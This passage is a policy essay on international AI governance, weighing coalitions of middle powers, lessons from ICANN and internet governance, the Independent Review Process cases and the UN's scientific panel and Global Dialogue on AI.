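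In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute in June 2026, Jordan Ryan argues that AI risks cross the borders of any coalition and that excluded countries may not cooperate. He is criticizing a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, not Snower and Twomey's paper. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out. Yet many are especially exposed to biological and cyber risks because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended. He doubts that they would cooperate with a system that rich countries designed without them.

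*Digital disintegration*, a scholarly article on the politics of AI infrastructure, argues more broadly that "techno-blocs", alliances in which states bring technology companies under their own strategic control, replace rules-based multilateralism with alignment that is often illiberal. Snower and Twomey's coalition would differ from these blocs if any country that adopted its rules could join. The abstract does not cover admission, so it is unclear whether the objection applies. For many states, a new coalition might also mean one more set of rules written by others. The Global Blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026) counts four competing models of AI governance that appeared within a fortnight in July, and observes that countries unlikely to host a leading laboratory effectively had to choose someone else's model.

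Snower and Twomey have part of an answer. They call coalitions "second-best yet effective", conceding that a worldwide agreement would be better, and their 2022 comparison with the industrial revolution implies that good rules can spread from a few countries to the rest. But industrialisation spread because it made countries richer and stronger. Rules that cost companies money need another reason to spread, such as the wish to trade with countries that have them. Their initiative has also begun to treat poorer regions as possible authors of the rules. The Global Solutions Initiative's *What role can LATAM take in coalition-based AI Governance?* announces a seminar in the same series, with speakers from Argentina, Chile and Mexico, on whether Latin American states could share regulators' expertise and negotiate as a bloc. Helping to write the rules in this way would meet Ryan's point better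 than being invited to join a finished system.

### Dependence on American and Chinese technology

The members would also have to discipline companies whose products they need. Chatham House finds that fear of losing access to technology makes middle powers less willing to adopt strict rules. The fear is reasonable after the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The members could not easily build replacements either, because no coalition of middle powers could match American investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private American investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and projects that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026.

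Enforcing compliance through trade would also invite trade retaliation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* reports that ten American technology lobby groups have sent US trade negotiators 260 complaints about digital rules in more than 40 countries. Restrictions on moving data across borders drew the most complaints, and a coalition built on control over personal data would probably need some of these restrictions.

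*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that states other than the United States and China reduce the dependence by pooling a modest amount of computing power. They would not try to produce everything themselves, but they would have enough to make their commitments credible and to change suppliers. That would help a government keep essential services running during a dispute, but it would not give its companies the best models.

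Middle powers could also join the US-led coalition that the heads of three leading AI companies called for in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Joining might secure access to American models but leave much of the rule-making to the country where the companies are based. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete at using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. A country that followed this advice would have more to lose from a dispute with its suppliers.

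Snower and Twomey reply to the charge of dependence that middle powers already have tools. The most important of these is probably access to their markets. The threat of losing that access may well be enough to enforce duties over personal data, which cost a company some revenue but leave its model intact. Most large foreign companies accepted the GDPR rather than leave Europe. The threat would be much weaker if a coalition told an American company to redesign its most capable model, because the company could stop offering that model to the coalition's members.

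## How others judge the comparison between AI and the internet

Other internet veterans have disagreed about whether their experience is useful for governing AI. They assess the comparison in general without naming Twomey, but most have inside experience of ICANN, and one took the organization to arbitration.

### Lessons about who takes part

Konstantinos Komaitis (2023), who had spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, made an early case for applying the internet's lessons to AI in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*. He drew three lessons. Neither states nor companies can answer every question a new technology raises, so they need each other's knowledge. Poorer countries should take part from the start, because the internet community has spent years trying to close a digital divide. Civil society should also take part,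 because it reminds states of human rights and companies of their users' freedoms.

These lessons would be good advice for almost any technology, so they hold even if AI is nothing like the internet. But they only concern who takes part in governance. Komaitis complained that the industry's commitments on AI were not binding, and wider participation would not make them binding.

Speakers at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, tried to be more specific in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and works for Google, had called the internet and AI "two different beasts" at the forum's previous meeting. Luca Belli quoted the remark and argued that the internet grew from open, decentralised technology, while a handful of companies control AI systems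 that outsiders can hardly inspect. Cerf replied in part that users adapt a model to their own needs whenever they prompt it. That is only a limited form of decentralisation, since the company still decides how the model behaves and whether to keep offering it.

Cerf was more persuasive about AI agents. He compared a chain of agents to the parlour game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes from person to person. Two new protocols, one for communication between agents and one for giving them context, are meant to prevent this. He thought they might also help establish which agent was responsible when something went wrong. For risky uses such as medical diagnosis, he wanted providers to show that they had taken widely agreed steps to protect users.

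William Drake, another speaker, warned against assuming that a new technology creates a demand for international rules. States agreed on radio frequencies because their signals would otherwise have interfered, and on telephone standards because their networks had to connect. He was not sure which parts of AI need this kind of coordination. Agents from different companies probably need it if they have to work together. But a protocol only delivers messages, so it would carry harmful instructions between agents just as email carries phishing.

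Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree with their customers and competitors to limit themselves. Domain name companies did so at ICANN, he recalled, because they feared strict competition rules from the US government. Andrew Campling rejected the internet as a starting point and saw a closer parallel in social media, where a few dominant companies join such efforts only when it benefits them. He preferred to begin with a legal duty of care, which Twomey and his co-authors also support.

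### One internet, many AIs

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee, thinks the internet's founders were lucky. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published on CircleID, he credits their success to the right time, place and people. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over the administration of names and numbers, and engineers had been debating for years how to run them. The domain name system also brought in money. Each name has to be unique, so companies can charge for it, and some of the revenue pays for ICANN and for wide participation in its work.

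People at the time wanted "one world, one Internet", Mok writes, but hardly anyone wants one AI. Most governments would like more suppliers to choose from, and they see national control over AI as protecting their independence, languages and cultures. Mok (2026), in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?*, adds that the United States gave the internet's core to non-profit bodies when most governments barely understood it. States now treat AI as an issue of industrial competition and national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, stated the American position in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, quotes him in his CircleID article *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*.

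Mok attributes the American handover to "generosity and foresight", which is too kind. Internet governance scholar Milton Mueller told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that other governments attacked the US position at a telecommunications conference in 2012, and that Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013 added to the pressure. By the time Washington gave up control, keeping it had become awkward. Governments might one day give up some control over AI for similar reasons, but they have far more to lose with AI than Washington had with a list of domain names.

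Mok still wants AI governance to become more multistakeholder. He asks whether there is room for "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics" and suggests that Taiwan could let civil society and engineers, as well as companies, take part in the supervised trials under its AI law.

### Addresses and conduct

Even people who admire ICANN point out how little it governs. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, describes ICANN's work as "an exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". Sophia Bekele, a former ICANN policy adviser, compares it to the keeper of an address book, who has no say in what people write in their letters. Most of the harm people fear from AI comes from the content it produces, which a body with a role like ICANN's would not control.

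One possible reply is that AI governance could adopt ICANN's methods even though ICANN governs something different. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) takes this approach, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. It credits ICANN with several features that Ostrom thought important: clear boundaries, rules made by the people they affect, monitoring, and penalties that increase step by step. An AI body could copy the last three, at least in theory. Clear boundaries are harder because AI covers everything from protein research to credit card fraud, and a rule that suits one use may be useless or harmful for another.

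Kleinwächter also thinks that broad participation carries over to AI, but he considers AI riskier and far more autonomous than the internet. Engineers could run the domain name system day to day without great danger, but he thinks AI needs binding rules, much as cars need regulated brakes.

### Bekele and the Independent Review cases

Bekele's main complaint is about accountability. She has a personal interest because her company, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run .africa and won its case under the Independent Review Process (IRP), but still did not get the domain. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she argues that the process fails even those who win. By her account, the arbitrators found that ICANN's Board had broken its bylaws, but a court later refused to hear her evidence of staff misconduct because her lawyers had told the arbitrators that she had no other forum.

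She lists other cases. In the .registry case, the company won and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the company's applications for .inc, .llc and .llp stayed rejected. Namecheap, a registrar, won on transparency, but the contracts it had challenged remained in force. The .persiangulf case ran for eleven years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the claimant had been legally dissolved since 2018.

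In a comment on Bekele's article, Mok disagreed that ICANN's accountability is merely "performative". He accepted her examples and admitted that civil society's role could look decorative on his "most cynical days", but said that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning, something nobody has done for AI. He also said that he had never proposed ICANN as a model for AI. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called it a "potential model".

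The cases support her on remedies more than on her larger claim that powerful interests have captured ICANN. She objects, for instance, that African governments opposed her application through the Governmental Advisory Committee. She calls this "sovereignty subcontracted", but one could also say the governments were using the role they had been given. Mueller agrees that ICANN avoided real accountability for years. He told Hendrix that ICANN abolished elections for its Board after voters had chosen critics, which is less flattering than the founders' account. He adds that ICANN had to overhaul its bylaws before the United States would give up its oversight in 2016. The .africa and .registry rulings came before the overhaul took effect, and the Namecheap ruling came after.

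Michael Palage, a lawyer with over 25 years' experience at ICANN, calls the present organisation "captured" and "broken" but still thinks its model is the best one for names and numbers.

### Mueller on self-government

Mueller would like to drop the word "multistakeholder". In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he says that nobody used it when ICANN was founded, and that people spoke of privatisation instead. The internet community adopted the new word between 2002 and 2005, during the UN summit where Twomey was made to leave, because it appealed to governments and campaigners. Mueller thinks it hid how radical ICANN was in letting private people govern themselves while governments only advised. He argues that any organisation can invite a lot of guests and call itself multistakeholder, and that what matters is who decides. By that test, Twomey's 2025 proposal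 to let governments set the goals gives up the most distinctive feature of ICANN, which he used to run.

Mueller does not think AI could have an equivalent of ICANN. He says he laughs when the UN or a group of think tanks calls for global governance of AI, because they have no "point of leverage". Everyone who uses the internet gains from a single set of names, so nobody has a reason to break away from it on their own. AI developers and states share no comparable interest. Even ICANN was hard to build. In 2002 Twomey's predecessor, Stuart Lynn, called it a failure and asked governments to rescue it.

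Mueller doesn't conclude that states should take over. According to Georgia Tech, his 2025 book warns that governments often turn technology into a weapon or a means of surveillance, and recommends considering industry self-regulation and new cross-border arrangements as well. His keynote describes how such a mix already works for online content, with platforms and volunteer fact-checkers doing much of the policing while states pursue serious criminals. This approach suits problems where one mistake does limited damage, but it is less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Mueller admitted to Hendrix that he does not know where a better balance between markets and regulation will come from.

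### A safety test with ICANN's parts

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. An ICANN for AI would want the model tested before release. ICANN's process for writing rules would be the easy part to copy. A task force of developers, biologists, security researchers and users would draft the test, governments would comment, and a board would adopt it.

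ICANN can refuse an entry in the root to a company that ignores its rules, but no AI body controls anything that a developer needs to release a model. The US government has relied on developers' consent. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A federal testing centre also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but in August it was still unclear whether these would be linked to the order's early-access scheme.

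These agreements are a weak substitute for ICANN's contracts, which commit registrars to future policies in advance. AI developers in a voluntary scheme make no such commitment, and none of the five is Chinese. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, it used its legal power over an American company. That is the closest anyone has come to the AI equivalent of removing a company from the internet's root, and it left the decision with one government, which ICANN was created to avoid.

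An appeal would be difficult too. A developer whose model failed the test could claim that the testers had broken their own rules, as a claimant does under the IRP. People who thought the test too lax would need the same right, because they would bear the risk. But arbitrators who judge only procedure could find that the testers had skipped a step without deciding whether the model was safe. They would also have to rule quickly, because a case that takes several years is of little use when the testers have 30 days. ICANN can move a wrongly awarded domain to another operator, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it up).

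### Chips, cloud computing and market access

Commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld suggests that computing power, distribution platforms or compliance rules might serve the root's function in AI governance, but he doubits that any would bind as tightly. People can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and run it themselves. He says existing models of this kind already handle a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory.

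His objection is strongest for models that are already out. Training a new frontier model still takes enormous numbers of chips, most of them in the United States, so a rule attached to chips could reach the few developers who matter most for the safety test. But a chip is sold once, after which the seller loses most of its control, whereas computers keep querying the root. Cloud computing is a better match because a provider can cut off a customer at any time. But some of the largest developers own their data centres, and competing cloud companies would all have to insist on the same test. Market access has the same weakness as trade-based compliance, because the developer can sell somewhere else.

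The root's most useful property is that people want to share it, and none of the three has that property. Few countries want to depend on the same chip supplier as everyone else, so a government that uses chips as leverage gives other countries a reason to make their own. ICANN avoided a similar danger when it refused Ukraine's request in 2022.

### The United Nations route

In August 2025 governments took a quite different approach, agreeing by consensus to create a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

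Non-state experts have the larger role on the panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, according to Kleinwächter, though two of the members are American. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In its first report, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the science.

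At the Dialogue, outsiders can speak but governments negotiate. Two ambassadors chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and under the UN's terms the chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, research and elsewhere. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, gave a keynote address (APC, 2026). But eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists an opening-day programme with two hours for the governments' plenary and one for everyone else's. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a follow-up meeting where participants asked for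 more openness about who shapes the agenda and for inclusion that was more than symbolic.

The division of roles affects what gets priority. Tanner and colleagues found that in the consultations before Geneva, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments also disagreed among themselves. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, but the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The article sees more hope of commitments on access to AI technology. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had described this pattern before the Dialogue met, writing that international work on AI includes many kinds of participants, but "in the shadow of the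 state hierarchy".

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Its chairs are supposed to consult governments and reach "common understandings" on priorities, considering other groups' contributions. No session after that is guaranteed. China is building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July to establish.

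Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, but could help other countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. In the case of the developer with the dangerous model, the panel could report which tests work and the Dialogue could make it easier for one country to accept another's results, but neither could delay the release.
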